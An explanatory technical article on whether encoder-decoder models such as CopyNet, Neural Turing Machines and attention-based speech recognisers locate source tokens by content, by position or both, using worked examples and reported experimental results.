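# Testing whether a neural sequence model reads its source by content or by position

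## Reading a source by content, by position, or by both

An encoder-decoder model is a neural network that turns one sequence into another, such as an English sentence into a French one, a recording into a transcript, or an article into a summary. Its encoder converts the source sequence into states, which are vectors of numbers. Its decoder reads these states as it writes the output one token at a time (a token is a word, a piece of a word or a single character). Language models such as GPT and Llama have no encoder, but encoder-decoder models remain relevant for translation and summarisation, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026). Language models that take in images through a vision encoder also do the same kind of reading.

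When a decoder copies a name or translates the fifth word of a sentence, it needs one particular state. It might select that state by its content, by its position in the sequence, or by both. Researchers often say which of these a trained model does, but this is harder to check than it looks, mostly because the same formula can do all three.

The earliest neural encoder-decoders could not select parts of the source by content or by position. In *Learning Phrase Representations using RNN Encoder-Decoder for Statistical Machine Translation* (2014), the encoder was a recurrent network, which takes in tokens one by one and updates a running state, and the decoder received only a single summary of the whole input. The model in *Sequence to Sequence Learning with Neural Networks* (2014) also encoded a sentence of any length as one fixed-size vector. Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014), in *Neural Machine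 Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, instead kept a separate state for every source word. On English-to-French translation, this raised the BLEU score, a measure of overlap with human translations, from 17.82 to 26.75 for models trained on sentences of up to 50 words, and the older design fell furthest behind on long sentences. The sequence of stored states is the source memory, and a read is one retrieval from it.

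### The attention read

Suppose the decoder is about to write output token $i$. The model of Bahdanau and colleagues compares the decoder's latest state, $s_{i-1}$, with every stored state $h_j$, where $j$ runs over the places in the source. A small network $a$, which learns together with the rest of the model, gives each comparison a score:

$$e_{ij} = a(s_{i-1}, h_j)$$

A function known as the softmax turns the scores into attention weights, which are non-negative and sum to one:

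$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(e_{ij})}{\sum_k \exp(e_{ik})}$$

The read then returns the weighted average of the stored states:

$$c_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij} h_j$$

If one score is much higher than the others, the result is nearly identical to the corresponding state. If two scores tie for highest, the decoder receives only a blend of the two states.

Later models mostly changed the score and kept the rest. Luong, Pham and Manning (2015), in *Effective Approaches to Attention-based Neural Machine Translation*, tried a plain dot product of the two states and a dot product with a learned matrix in between. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the Transformer, which computes a query vector from the decoder and a key and a value vector from each encoder state. The score is the dot product of query and key, divided by the square root of their dimension, and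 the model uses the resulting weights to average the values. This is cross-attention, unlike self-attention, in which a sequence reads from itself. Each Transformer layer has several attention heads, eight in the original model, which perform these reads in parallel, each with its own weights.

A model's addressing strategy is the rule by which it selects the state to read. In content-based addressing, the model selects a state because what the state represents matches what the decoder needs. One variety, context matching, is important for copying. It finds where the last few output tokens occur in the source and reads what follows. In position-based addressing (called "location-based" in older papers), the model selects a state because of its position. It may go to the nth position (addressing by absolute position) or move a fixed distance from the previous read (addressing by step). A hybrid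 strategy uses both content and position.

### Addressing in the Neural Turing Machine

Much of this vocabulary comes from Graves, Wayne and Danihelka (2014), who in *Neural Turing Machines* connected a controller network to a matrix of memory rows that it could read and write. They wanted addressing by position as well as by content because a program that multiplies x by y has to find both numbers whatever their values are, so it needs an address that does not depend on the contents.

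At each time step $t$ the machine builds its weights in four operations. It begins with content. The controller emits a key $k_t$, and the machine compares the key with each memory row $M_t(i)$ by cosine similarity $K$, with a strength $\beta_t$ that makes the focus sharper or vaguer:

$$w^c_t(i) = \frac{\exp(\beta_t K[k_t, M_t(i)])}{\sum_j \exp(\beta_t K[k_t, M_t(j)])}$$

So far this is an attention read under another name. Next comes interpolation. A gate $g_t$ between 0 and 1 mixes these weights with the weights from the previous time step:

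$$w^g_t = g_t\, w^c_t + (1 - g_t)\, w_{t-1}$$

With the gate at 0, the content lookup drops out and the focus stays where it was. Then the machine shifts the focus. The controller emits a set of weights $s_t$ over the allowed moves, for example one place back, no move, and one place forward, and a convolution slides the focus accordingly, wrapping round at the ends of the memory:

$$\tilde{w}_t(i) = \sum_j w^g_t(j)\, s_t(i-j)$$

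A shift that divides its weight among several moves blurs the focus. For example, weights of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1 spread a focus on one row over three rows. The last operation, sharpening, reduces this blurring by raising every weight to a power $\gamma_t \geq 1$ and rescaling the results to sum to one. With a power of 2, the middle weight in this example rises from 0.8 to about 0.97.

The machine can look up a row by content, look up a row and then move to its neighbour, or ignore content and step along the memory. Graves and colleagues trained the machine to copy random sequences of up to 20 vectors. From its memory use, they inferred that it jumped to the start of the stored sequence by content and then advanced one row at a time. On a sequence of 120 vectors, it duplicated one vector, and every later vector came out one place late. This error is to be expected if the machine finds each position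 from the previous one, because a slip then never corrects itself. Faria and Candido Junior (2026), in *Parallelizable Neural Turing Machines*, removed the content lookup, kept the shifts, and still got perfect accuracy on a set of algorithmic tasks at lengths the model had not seen in training.

Meng, Lu and colleagues (2015), in *A Deep Memory-Based Architecture for Sequence-to-Sequence Learning*, applied the Neural Turing Machine's addressing terms to sequence-to-sequence models. They treated attention as a special case of its content-based read, and defined location-based, content-based and hybrid addressing for the memories of their own architecture. Their location-based read at time $t$ returns the $t$-th state, and their hybrid read concatenates that state with the result of a content-based read. They use "location" in a slightly different sense, for an absolute position rather than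 a step from the previous focus as in the Neural Turing Machine. Luong and colleagues used the same word for weights that depend only on the decoder's state, $a_t = \mathrm{softmax}(W_a h_t)$, which also amounts to specifying a position directly.

### Permitted, stored and used

Someone who calls a model content-based may mean that its formula permits only content-based reads, that its stored states contain only content, or that the trained model uses content to find its place in the source. Evidence for one of these claims is often weak evidence for the others.

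*Attention-Based Models for Speech Recognition* (Chorowski, Bahdanau and colleagues, 2015) gives the clearest definitions in terms of the attention formula. Attention is content-based if its weights depend on the decoder's state and the stored states, location-based if they depend on the decoder's state and the previous weights, and hybrid if they depend on all three. Ordinary cross-attention is content-based by this definition, and *Transformers are Stateless Differentiable Neural Computers* (Tang and Xie, 2026) also describes it as a content-based read of a memory that the encoder fills once. Some current designs are more purely content-based, such as the decoder in *Fast Byte Latent Transformer* (2026), which has no position encodings in its cross-attention.

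None of this shows how a trained model finds its place, because "content" here means anything the state contains. Graves and colleagues recognized this early on, calling content-based addressing "strictly more general" than location-based addressing because the content of a memory row could include its location.

The formula is content-based by every definition above, but it can still address the source by absolute position. Suppose the source has seven tokens and each stored state has two parts, $h_j = [x_j; p_j]$, where $x_j$ identifies the token and $p_j$ is a list of seven numbers with a 1 in slot $j$ and 0 elsewhere. Suppose also that the decoder's query has zeros everywhere except a 5 in slot seven of the position part. The dot product is then 5 for the seventh state and 0 for the other six, so the softmax gives the seventh state a weight of $e^5/(e^5+6)$, or about 0.96, whatever the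 tokens are.

Addressing by step also requires a way to get from the code for place six to the code for place seven. In the Transformer, Vaswani and colleagues add a position code to each token's vector before the encoder. They built the codes from sine and cosine waves so that, for any fixed $k$, the code for place $n+k$ is a linear function of the code for place $n$. They hypothesised that this would make it easy for the model to attend by relative position. If a read returns the code for place six, a single matrix can turn it into a query for place seven.

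With position codes in the states, content and position also mix inside a single score. Write the decoder's vector as $u + p$ and a stored one as $x + p'$, each a token part plus a position part, with a learned matrix $W$ between them. The score is then

$$(u+p)^\top W (x+p') = u^\top W x + u^\top W p' + p^\top W x + p^\top W p'$$

so it has a content-content term, a position-position term and two crossed ones. *Self-Attention as Distributional Projection* (2025) gives a reading of the corresponding terms in self-attention. The crossed ones tie a word to a role-like slot such as subject or object. After several layers the states are no longer tidy sums, and nobody can simply read the four parts off a trained model.

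Recurrent encoders do not need an explicit position code, because the state for the seventh word comes after six earlier updates and can carry a trace of how many there were. Chorowski and colleagues found signs that a purely content-based speech model had learned to track its position in the recording. A recurrent encoder also stores information about neighbouring words. Bahdanau and colleagues ran one network forwards and another backwards over the source, so that each state summarises the words on both sides. The decoder can then match context in one read, by comparing what it has just written with the state's record of the preceding words. Without such a record, identical tokens would get identical scores wherever they stood. The record has limited capacity, as Chorowski and colleagues point out, so context cannot always separate similar passages.

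Reading by position can also depend indirectly on content. In the location-based formula of Luong and colleagues, the weights are not computed directly from the stored states. But in one version, the decoder's input at each step includes a vector that incorporates the result of the previous read, so where the decoder reads may still depend on what it read before.

A trained model's attention can depend on position in ways its formula does not suggest. Many decoder-only models use rotary position encoding, which rotates queries and keys so that position enters the attention score only as the distance between two tokens. In *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?*, Ruscio, Nanni and Silvestri (2026) nevertheless found modest traces of absolute position in the attention of three such models. In the most affected head of each model, absolute position added 0.05,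 0.11 and 0.24 to the share of variance that distance alone explained, and the effect was mostly in the first 25 tokens. Part of it came from the rule that a token may attend only to itself and earlier tokens, which does not apply to cross-attention. The rest came from position information in the states themselves, which could also affect cross-attention.

Training can also fail to find a strategy that the formula permits. In *Decoupling the "What" and "Where" with Polar Coordinate Positional Embedding*, Gopalakrishnan, Csordás and colleagues (2025) trained Transformers to find a given character in a string and name the character a given number of places to its left or right. The model reached 11% accuracy with rotary encoding, in which content also alters the preferred distance, and 95% with an encoding that keeps content and distance separate.

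If a researcher can train a small classifier to recover each state's position from the state itself, the information is there, but the model may not use it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability methods, describes "leftover" information from earlier processing that no later computation uses. Attention weights show where the model read but not why. Bahdanau and colleagues printed the weights for the translation of "European Economic Area" into "zone économique européenne", in which the model jumped ahead to "Area" and then moved back one word at a time. The model would follow that path if it matched each French word to its English counterpart, but also if it moved by position, jumping ahead and then taking two steps back. To find out which it did, a researcher has to change something and watch the output. One way is an interchange intervention, which replaces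 an internal state in one run with the matching state from a run on another input.

### Seven tokens

A small example shows how useful copied output alone can be. The task is to copy the source "p a b q a b r", and the decoder has written "p a b q a b", so the correct next token is r.

A decoder that matches only its last token, b, finds it at places three and six. The next tokens are q and r, so the two matches tie. Matching the last two tokens does not help, because "a b" also occurs twice with the same two continuations. If the two candidate states each score 5 and the other five score 0, each candidate gets a weight of about 0.49. If the decoder picks q, it may write "a b" again and loop. Matching three tokens breaks the tie, since "q a b" occurs once and is followed by r. Counting to place seven or moving one place on from place six also gives r.

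An r in the output is therefore evidence against matching on one or two tokens, but it doesn't distinguish among the other rules. If the source is instead "p a b q p a b r" and the decoder has copied the first seven tokens, three-token matching, which succeeded before, now ties because "p a b" occurs twice. The position rules are unaffected.

| Rule | Next token in "p a b q a b r", after six | Next token in "p a b q p a b r", after seven |
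|---|---|---|
| Match the last token | q or r | q or r |
| Match the last two | q or r | q or r |
| Match the last three | r | q or r |
| Match the last four | r | r |
| Go to the nth place | r | r |
| Step one place on | r | r |

Four-token matching works on both sources. It would fail on a source with a longer repeat, but five-token matching would then work, and so on. A matcher that could use everything it had copied, back to a marker for the start of the source, would never find more than one match, so no amount of correct copying from the beginning could distinguish it from a model that counts.

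The table cannot separate the two position rules from each other either, because they agree when a copy begins at the first token and skips nothing. They differ when the copy starts in the middle. If the decoder begins at place three of the first source and writes "b q a b", a rule that counts output tokens next points to place five, which holds an a, while a rule that steps on from the last read points to place seven, which holds an r.

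A model can match letters by their identities, but it reads every out-of-vocabulary word as the same "unknown" symbol. In a long run of such words, every short match therefore ties with many others. *Incorporating Copying Mechanism in Sequence-to-Sequence Learning* (Gu, Lu and colleagues, 2016) offers successful copying of such runs as its main evidence that its model, CopyNet, uses hybrid addressing, by both content and position.

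## CopyNet's claim, and what copying long spans of unknown words shows

An ordinary encoder-decoder can't produce many names, because its decoder picks every word from a fixed vocabulary that doesn't include them. Gu and colleagues give the example of a reply to "Hello Jack, my name is Chandralekha". The decoder can write "Nice to meet you", but if the name isn't in its vocabulary, it can only finish with the unknown symbol. CopyNet can also copy words directly from the source.

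CopyNet's encoder is the pair of forward and backward recurrent networks that Bahdanau and colleagues used, which stores a state $h_j$ for each source word $x_j$. The decoder is also a recurrent network, and its state just before it writes word $t$ is $s_t$. CopyNet differs from earlier models in how the decoder chooses a word and what it receives after writing one.

### Generating and copying under one softmax

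At each step the decoder scores every word in the vocabulary and, separately, every place in the source. The first kind of score, $\psi_g$, is the usual one. It compares the decoder's state with a learned vector for each vocabulary word. The copy score compares the decoder's state with what the encoder stored at place $j$:

$$\psi_c(x_j) = \tanh(h_j^\top W_c)\, s_t$$

Here $W_c$ is a learned matrix. Luong and colleagues used the same formula for attention, a dot product with a matrix in between, but without the tanh, which squashes each number to between −1 and 1. Gu and colleagues found that the tanh made it work better.

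A single softmax then turns both sets of scores into probabilities. For a word that is in the vocabulary and also occurs in the source, the probability is

$$p(y_t) = \frac{1}{Z}\Big(e^{\psi_g(y_t)} + \sum_{j:\,x_j = y_t} e^{\psi_c(x_j)}\Big)$$

The first term is zero for a word that occurs only in the source, and the second is zero for a word that does not occur there. $Z$ sums the exponentials for all vocabulary words, the unknown symbol and all source positions, so generating and copying compete for the same probability mass. The training data does not need labels showing when to copy. When the correct next word appears in the source, training raises its copy score along with its probability, and one of the two modes usually comes to dominate.

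Because of the sum over $j$, a word that appears more than once in the source gets a single combined probability. Suppose a name appears at two places, each with a copy score of 3, and everything else in $Z$ comes to 20. The name then gets a probability of $2e^3/(2e^3+20)$, or about 0.67. If the decoder writes the name, the output does not show whether one place had a higher score than the other, or which one.

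### The selective read

CopyNet reads its source memory in two ways. The attentive read is the weighted average that section 1 described. The selective read happens after the decoder has written a word. An ordinary decoder would receive only that word's embedding, the vector that represents the word in the model. CopyNet's decoder receives the embedding joined to a second vector, $\zeta(y_{t-1})$, which it fetches from the places where the word occurs in the source:

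$$\zeta(y_{t-1}) = \sum_j \rho_{tj} h_j, \qquad \rho_{tj} = \begin{cases} \frac{1}{K}\, p(x_j, \text{copy} \mid s_{t-1}) & \text{if } x_j = y_{t-1} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

$K$ rescales the weights so that they sum to one. If the word occurs once in the source, its position gets all the weight. If it occurs at positions three and eight, and the decoder gave them copy probabilities of 0.6 and 0.2 when it wrote the word, their weights are 0.75 and 0.25. If the word does not occur in the source, $\zeta$ is a vector of zeros.

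Gu and colleagues hypothesised that CopyNet's two reads address the source differently. In their view, the attentive read depends mostly on meaning and on what would fluently come next, so it can jump long distances, while the selective read moves along the source by position. Suppose the selective read has just returned the state at place $\ell$, and that this state contains some information about its position. If the decoder's next state update acts as "location ← location+1", the next copy score will favour place $\ell+1$. The decoder then copies the word at that place, the selective read returns that word's state, and the cycle repeats. Unlike the Neural Turing Machine, CopyNet has no shift operation, so training would have to produce the "+1" in the ordinary weights of a recurrent network.

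Gu and colleagues conceded that it is "hard to verify the exact addressing strategy" directly, but they thought their experiments gave strong evidence for it. The most salient evidence, they wrote, was that a properly trained CopyNet can copy a fairly long segment full of out-of-vocabulary words, although the stored states of such words lack semantic information. They also noticed that its summaries tend to repeat consecutive words of the source but join distant segments, which they took as a sign that addressing by content and addressing by position work together.

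### Results on strings, news and dialogue

The first experiment used artificial strings. Gu and colleagues made 200 rewriting rules with 200 examples each, and trained on half the examples. Each rule had 5 to 20 symbols and variables, with each variable standing for a random string of 1 to 15 symbols. An answer was correct only if the whole output matched. They compared CopyNet with two encoder-decoders, one that summarises its source in a single vector and one with attention.

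| Rule type | Example | One vector | With attention | CopyNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drop x | a b c d **x** e f → c d g | 100% | 99.0% | 97.3% |
| Copy x | a b c d **x** e f → c d **x** g | 3.3% | 69.4% | 93.7% |
| Copy x twice | a b c d **x** e f → **x** d **x** g | 1.5% | 22.3% | 98.3% |
| Copy x, drop y | a b **y** d **x** e f → **x** d i g | 2.9% | 40.7% | 68.2% |
| Copy both | a b **y** d **x** e f → **x** d **y** g | 0.0% | 2.6% | 77.5% |

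CopyNet far outperforms both competitors wherever there is something to copy. Both lack the copy mode and the selective read, so the gap does not show how much either part contributed.

These scores give some evidence about addressing. In the last two examples, x starts after y and both vary in length, so the start of x is at no fixed distance from either end of the source. A purely positional rule could not find it, so a model that succeeds has to use the symbol d, or something like it, as a landmark. The test gives little evidence about how the decoder moves through x after that. All the symbols come from one vocabulary of 1,000. If the strings are uniformly random, a string of 15 symbols contains a repeat only about one time in ten. Chance matches with the rest of the source are more common, but most strings will have none. A decoder could therefore copy most strings by finding the last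 symbol it wrote and reading the next one. If it matched the last two symbols, it would almost never find more than one match.

The second experiment was summarisation on LCSTS, a collection of about 2.4 million short Chinese news texts with summaries from the social network Sina Weibo. ROUGE measured the overlap with a human-written summary in single units (ROUGE-1), pairs of units (ROUGE-2) and the longest common sequence (ROUGE-L).

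| Model | Unit | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With attention | characters | 29.9 | 17.4 | 27.2 |
| With attention | words | 26.8 | 16.1 | 24.1 |
| CopyNet | characters | 34.4 | 21.6 | 31.3 |
| CopyNet | words | 35.0 | 22.3 | 32.0 |

The older model does worse with words than with characters, even with a vocabulary of 50,000 words, and Gu and colleagues suggest that too many words are still missing from that vocabulary. CopyNet does slightly better with words than with characters, using a vocabulary of only 10,000 words. This is decent indirect evidence that CopyNet copes with unknown words, but it doesn't show how CopyNet finds them.

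For the third experiment, Gu and colleagues collected 173 patterns of question and reply from the Chinese forum Baidu Tieba and filled their slots with names, dates and the like. They trained the models on 6,500 pairs and tested them on 1,500. When the training and test fillers came from the same pool, CopyNet's first answer was exactly right 61.2% of the time, compared with 44.1% for the model with attention. When no test filler had appeared in training, CopyNet fell to 50.5% and the other model to 13.5%.

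Only some of this evidence involves out-of-vocabulary words. The artificial strings contain none. In the dialogue test the fillers were new, but both models worked character by character, and a new name can consist entirely of familiar characters. The news texts do contain many unknown words, but ROUGE doesn't score them separately. The evidence that Gu and colleagues put first, the long copied runs of unknown words, consists of printed examples. They don't report how often CopyNet copied such runs correctly, or how accuracy changed with the length of the run.

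One of the eight printed news examples concerns a factory that has closed. The model with attention wrote "Shenzhen" and a row of unknown symbols. CopyNet named the company and then copied a phrase about 20 workers sitting scattered in the shade. In the source, the words for "scattered" and "in the shade" are out-of-vocabulary, but the word for "sit" between them is in the vocabulary, as is the word for "workers". These known words could help a decoder track its position in the source.

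### What still distinguishes unknown words

The encoder receives the same symbol for every unknown word, so the decoder cannot tell these words apart by meaning. It still copies them in the right order, so it must be using their positions.

This rules out matching words by their embeddings alone, but tracking position is not the only remaining strategy. Take the source "said A B C D today", where the capitals stand for four different out-of-vocabulary words. The encoder receives "said", four identical symbols and "today". CopyNet also keeps the actual words so that it can output them, and the selective read uses them in the condition $x_j = y_{t-1}$, which compares words rather than embeddings. After the decoder writes B, only the third source position meets the condition, so that position gets a weight of 1 whatever its copy score was. The decoder can thus find its place in the source by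 content, without having tracked position, even though the four words share one embedding.

The decoder still has to get from B to C, and the equations allow more than one way. It could read off a position and add one, as Gu and colleagues supposed. It could also use the surrounding words. When the forward network reaches B, it has processed "said" and two unknown symbols, and at C it has processed "said" and three. The backward network, coming from "today", has processed three unknown symbols at B and two at C. The four states therefore differ, and a decoder could learn that the third unknown word after "said" follows the second, wherever "said" appears. The decoder could also use the overlap between neighbouring states. The encoder computes the forward state at C from the forward state at B, so the state at C may retain some record of the one before it, and the decoder could look for the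 state whose record best fits what it has just read.

Counting from a known word is arguably a hybrid strategy, since the model has to recognise the word and then count. If CopyNet does this, Gu and colleagues' general claim is right, but their more specific account, in which the decoder takes a location in the source and adds one, is wrong or at least incomplete.

Copying 30 unknown words in a row would be much better evidence of counting than copying three, but "fairly long" could mean either. When a recurrent network receives the same symbol repeatedly, each repetition may change its state less than the last. If every step halves the change, then after ten unknown words neighbouring forward states differ by about a thousandth of the original amount, and the decoder can hardly use them to tell how far each word is from the last known one. The backward states have the same problem in the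 middle of a very long run. An encoder that keeps an accurate count would avoid it.

### Sources that would separate the rivals

Some source sequences would distinguish these strategies. In the table below, the decoder copies the whole source from its first word, and capitals again stand for out-of-vocabulary words. The second source repeats one unknown word, and in the third all the unknown words have the same neighbours.

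| Rule for the next word | "said A B C D today", after "said A B" | "said A B A C today", after "said A B A" | "the A of the B of the C", after "the A of the" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match the last word as the encoder receives it | B, C, D or today | A, B, C or today | A, B or C |
| Match the last word by its spelling | C | B or C | A, B or C |
| Count from the last known word | C | C | A, B or C |
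| Step one place on, or go to the nth place | C | C | B |

Gu and colleagues relied on sources like the first, which three of the four rules copy correctly. In the second, A appears twice, so its spelling no longer shows which occurrence the decoder has just copied. In the third, each unknown word comes right after "the", so counting from the nearest known word gives a three-way tie, and only the positional rules reliably continue with B.

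A source such as "said A A A A today" is a weak test because every position in the run holds the same word. A decoder that loses track of its position still writes A, and the error shows only at the end of the run, if it writes too many or too few copies.

CopyNet can do more than the second rule because its selective read uses the previous step's copy probabilities to break ties. If the second A had the higher copy probability when the decoder wrote the word, it gets most of the weight. Gu and colleagues report that when a word occurs several times, the weight often concentrates on one occurrence. This is better evidence than the copying of unknown words because spelling cannot explain it. Neighbouring words still could, and they do not report how often this happened or which words surrounded the repeats. The decoder's recurrent state may also carry traces of several earlier words, in which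 case CopyNet could get B in the third source by matching "A of the". As with the letters in section 1, ruling out a longer match would require a longer repeat.

### Long copies without a selective read

If copying long spans depended on the selective read, models without one should fail at it. *Get To The Point* (See, Liu and Manning, 2017) describes a summariser that is similar to CopyNet but simpler. At each step, the model computes a number between 0 and 1 that divides the probability between generating and copying, and it uses the ordinary attention weights as the copy probabilities. After writing a word, the decoder receives only that word's embedding, so it has no selective read.

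This model copies long spans anyway. From a news article about Nigeria, it copied "his administration is confident it will be able to thwart criminals", eleven words in a row. It also wrote the new president's name, Muhammadu Buhari, though both words were out-of-vocabulary. A comparable model without copying wrote two unknown-word symbols instead. So neither long copies nor short runs of unknown words are specific evidence for the loop that Gu and colleagues described.

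See and colleagues then added coverage, a running total of the attention each source word has received. Coverage enters the attention score, which makes the attention hybrid by the definitions of Chorowski and colleagues. With coverage, the model copied whole article sentences 35% of the time, compared with 1.3% for the human-written summaries. The eleven-word copy came from the version without coverage, whose attention formula is purely content-based.

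The name "Buhari" also shows how little a correct word reveals about how the model read the source. It appears three times in the printed part of the article, and the model adds up the attention on all three, so attending to any of them can produce the name. See and colleagues observed that their model often copies a word while attending to several of its occurrences at once. In such cases the model didn't read from a single place, so the question of how it found that place doesn't apply.

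### Identical outputs from different mechanisms

The difficulty also arises outside copying. *Process-Constituted Intelligence* (2026) uses the term weak equivalence for two systems that match on outputs, and points out that the match gives no information about how either system produced those outputs.

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small networks to add numbers modulo 59, where sums wrap round as on a clock. They described two algorithms, both of which start by placing the numbers on a circle. The Clock algorithm adds the two angles. On a twelve-hour clock, for example, 10 is at 300 degrees and 3 is at 90. These add to 390 degrees, which is 30 after a full turn, or 1 o'clock. The Pizza algorithm averages the two points instead. Their midpoint lies on a line through the centre whose direction depends only on the sum, so the network can get the answer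 from that direction.

Both algorithms reach 100% accuracy, but the scores behind their answers differ. With $w = 2\pi k/59$ for some whole number $k$, the scores for a candidate answer $c$ are

$$Q_{\text{Clock}} = \cos(w(a+b-c)), \qquad Q_{\text{Pizza}} = \left|\cos\!\left(\tfrac{w(a-b)}{2}\right)\right| \cos(w(a+b-c))$$

Both formulas peak at the correct sum. The extra factor in the second is zero when the two numbers lie opposite each other on the circle, because their midpoint is then the centre and has no direction. Networks get round this by using several circles with different spacings. When Zhong and colleagues left one of their networks with a single circle, its accuracy fell to 32.8%, and with three circles it was 91.4%. The Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in the single-circle scores, and the Clock formula about 75%. They also compared how strongly the output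 responded to small changes in each input. The Pizza algorithm requires symmetrical responses, and this network's were 99.37% symmetrical. The figure was 33.36% for a second network, which they identified as a Clock.

Later work disputes that these are two algorithms. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, treat both as versions of one more abstract procedure, which narrows down the answer by combining several coarse remainders. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, re-examined the trained networks that Zhong and colleagues had released. They found the same disc-shaped pattern in the first layer of the supposed Clock as in the Pizza, and concluded that the Clock does not arise naturally in practice. The number of mechanisms evidently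 depends on how finely one describes them, and so does whether counting from a known word and counting from the start of the source are one mechanism or two. Accuracy could not have settled the dispute, since it was 100% throughout.

Networks whose algorithms are known provide a cleaner case. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) hard-coded six procedures for checking whether a list of ten numbers contains each of 1 to 10 exactly once. Four procedures sort the list and two count. They made 100 variants of each, and all 600 Transformers scored at least 96%. They then measured how well the internal states of one network can be mapped linearly onto those of another. On a scale from 0 to 1, pairs of different sorting procedures scored 0.43 on average, while pairs of a sorting and a counting procedure scored 0.01.

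In the extreme case, no behavioural test can distinguish two mechanisms. In *The price of knowing how a network computes*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) built a recurrent network and a simple chain of units whose outputs have exactly the same probabilities for every input when read after a fixed delay. Recording a single internal unit distinguishes them with odds of 20 to 1 after about 17 trials. The researchers also trained 30 recurrent networks to report whether a binary sequence contained an odd or even number of ones. All were 100% accurate, but they differed in how many hidden units carried the answer.

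CopyNet is easier to test than the two constructed networks. Most of the rival rules give different outputs on some source, so an experimenter who chooses the right sources can tell them apart by output alone. Where the rules always agree, as counting and matching everything copied so far do, the evidence has to come from inside the network, and even that may fit more than one rule. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three units to compute "one or the other but not both", and used interchange interventions to test two different algorithms against it. Both algorithms got perfect scores, each at several locations in the network.

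## Tests with lengthened speech: content-based attention that had learned to track position

The CopyNet paper inferred the model's strategy from ordinary test output. Another approach is to give a model inputs unlike its training data and look at how it fails. Chorowski and colleagues did this in 2015 with a speech recogniser whose attention was content-based by their own definition (see section 1). They expected it to confuse similar sounds in different parts of a recording, but it worked well until they lengthened the recordings. The way it then failed suggested that it had been tracking its position.

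### A score that should confuse similar sounds

The recogniser turned speech into phonemes, the basic sounds of a language. Chorowski and colleagues used TIMIT, a collection of English recordings that mostly last less than five seconds. The encoder was a stack of forward and backward recurrent networks, and it stored one state $h_j$ for each frame, a very short slice of sound. At output step $i$, the baseline model scored frame $j$ as

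$$e_{ij} = w^\top \tanh(W s_{i-1} + V h_j + b)$$

where $s_{i-1}$ is the decoder's state, $w$ and $b$ are learned vectors, and $W$ and $V$ are learned matrices. Like any purely content-based score, it cannot separate two frames whose states are identical. Speech makes this a bigger problem than translation does, because a recording has thousands of frames and the same few dozen phonemes keep coming back.

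The group had already encountered the problem in *End-to-end Continuous Speech Recognition using Attention-based Recurrent NN* (Chorowski, Bahdanau and colleagues, 2014). The paper showed the attention weights of a model that could select any frame and had trouble with a repeated k sound. The group added a learned gate that multiplied each frame's weight by a number that depended on the frame's distance from the previous read. After training, the gate favoured frames about four places ahead and strongly suppressed all earlier frames.

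The 2015 baseline had no such gate, yet its phoneme error rate on the test set was only 18.7%, close to the 17.7% of an established rival design. Its attention moved steadily from left to right even when a k sound was repeated, so the stored states for the two sounds must have differed in some way.

### Joining recordings end to end

Chorowski and colleagues made longer recordings by either repeating a single test utterance or joining different utterances chosen at random. Each recording contained up to 15 utterances, with 0.05 seconds of silence between them.

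The first test used forced alignment. The decoder had to output the correct phonemes, so that one wrong phoneme could not disrupt the steps after it, and its attention weights were examined at each step. A phoneme counted as correctly aligned if 90% of the attention weight fell within its true time span, extended by 20 frames on each side.

The baseline could align recordings of up to about 120 phonemes when one utterance was repeated, and about 150 when the utterances differed. In longer recordings it aligned only about 50 phonemes. It followed roughly the first 40 correctly, then jumped to the end of the recording and cycled over the last 10. Chorowski and colleagues concluded that the model had learned to track its approximate location, but only over the lengths in its training data. Beyond those lengths, the tracking saturated. In training, a decoder that far along would have been near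 the end of the recording, which may be why the model jumped there.

They also tried to prevent the jump by letting the baseline read, at each step, only from a window around the middle of its previous read, for example 75 frames on either side. Similar sounds within the window now confused it in the middle of very long recordings, but not near the beginning. With seven repetitions of the phrase "Michael colored", the first two aligned cleanly. From the third onwards, a second band of attention ran parallel to the correct one. This is what one would expect if the baseline had used position to tell the repetitions apart, then lost track of position and had only content left to use.

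### How well a saturating tracker fits

Context matching could also explain the window result. The encoder's states contain some information about the surrounding sounds, and the first repetitions of "Michael colored" have distinctive surroundings because they come near the start of the recording. The middle repetitions have nearly identical surroundings, so a model that matches by context would confuse them too.

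The recordings made from different utterances are harder to explain this way. The sounds around a phoneme in these recordings usually differ from those around its other occurrences, so a model that matches context should get much further than it does with repetitions. But the baseline's limit rose only from 120 phonemes with repetitions to 150 here, so it seems to have depended mostly on length.

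The baseline could align a whole recording of 120 phonemes, but in a much longer recording it had lost its place by the 60th. Whether it could find the 60th phoneme therefore depended on how much speech came afterwards, so a simple counter that stops at 40 does not fit the results either. The backward network may explain this dependence, because it gives each state some information about the distance to the end. In a recording of moderate length, every frame may be close enough to one end or the other for its position to be tracked. Chorowski and colleagues did not test this possibility.

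The baseline can't have only tracked position, because phonemes vary in duration and position alone doesn't determine exactly where the next one is. For this reason, Chorowski and colleagues expected purely location-based attention to do badly on speech. Most likely the baseline used approximate position to narrow the search and content to pick the frame, so its addressing was hybrid even though its formula was content-based. The failure doesn't show whether it addressed by absolute position or by step, because both rules need stored states that mark position and would fail where those marks stop being distinct.

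### Adding the previous weights to the score

Chorowski and colleagues then gave the attention direct information about its previous read. Their location-aware attention convolves the previous weights $\alpha_{i-1}$ with a set of learned filters $F$ and adds the result to the score:

$$f_i = F * \alpha_{i-1}, \qquad e_{ij} = w^\top \tanh(W s_{i-1} + V h_j + U f_{ij} + b)$$

The model used ten filters, each 201 frames wide. For each frame $j$, the score receives ten numbers that describe how the previous weights were distributed up to 100 frames on either side. Suppose the previous read put all its weight on frame 300, and one filter responds only to weight four frames back. That filter gives a high value at frame 304 and zero elsewhere. If the previous read was at frame 3,300, the filter gives the same high value at frame 3,304. The model can therefore learn to step from one read to the next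 without a code for absolute position.

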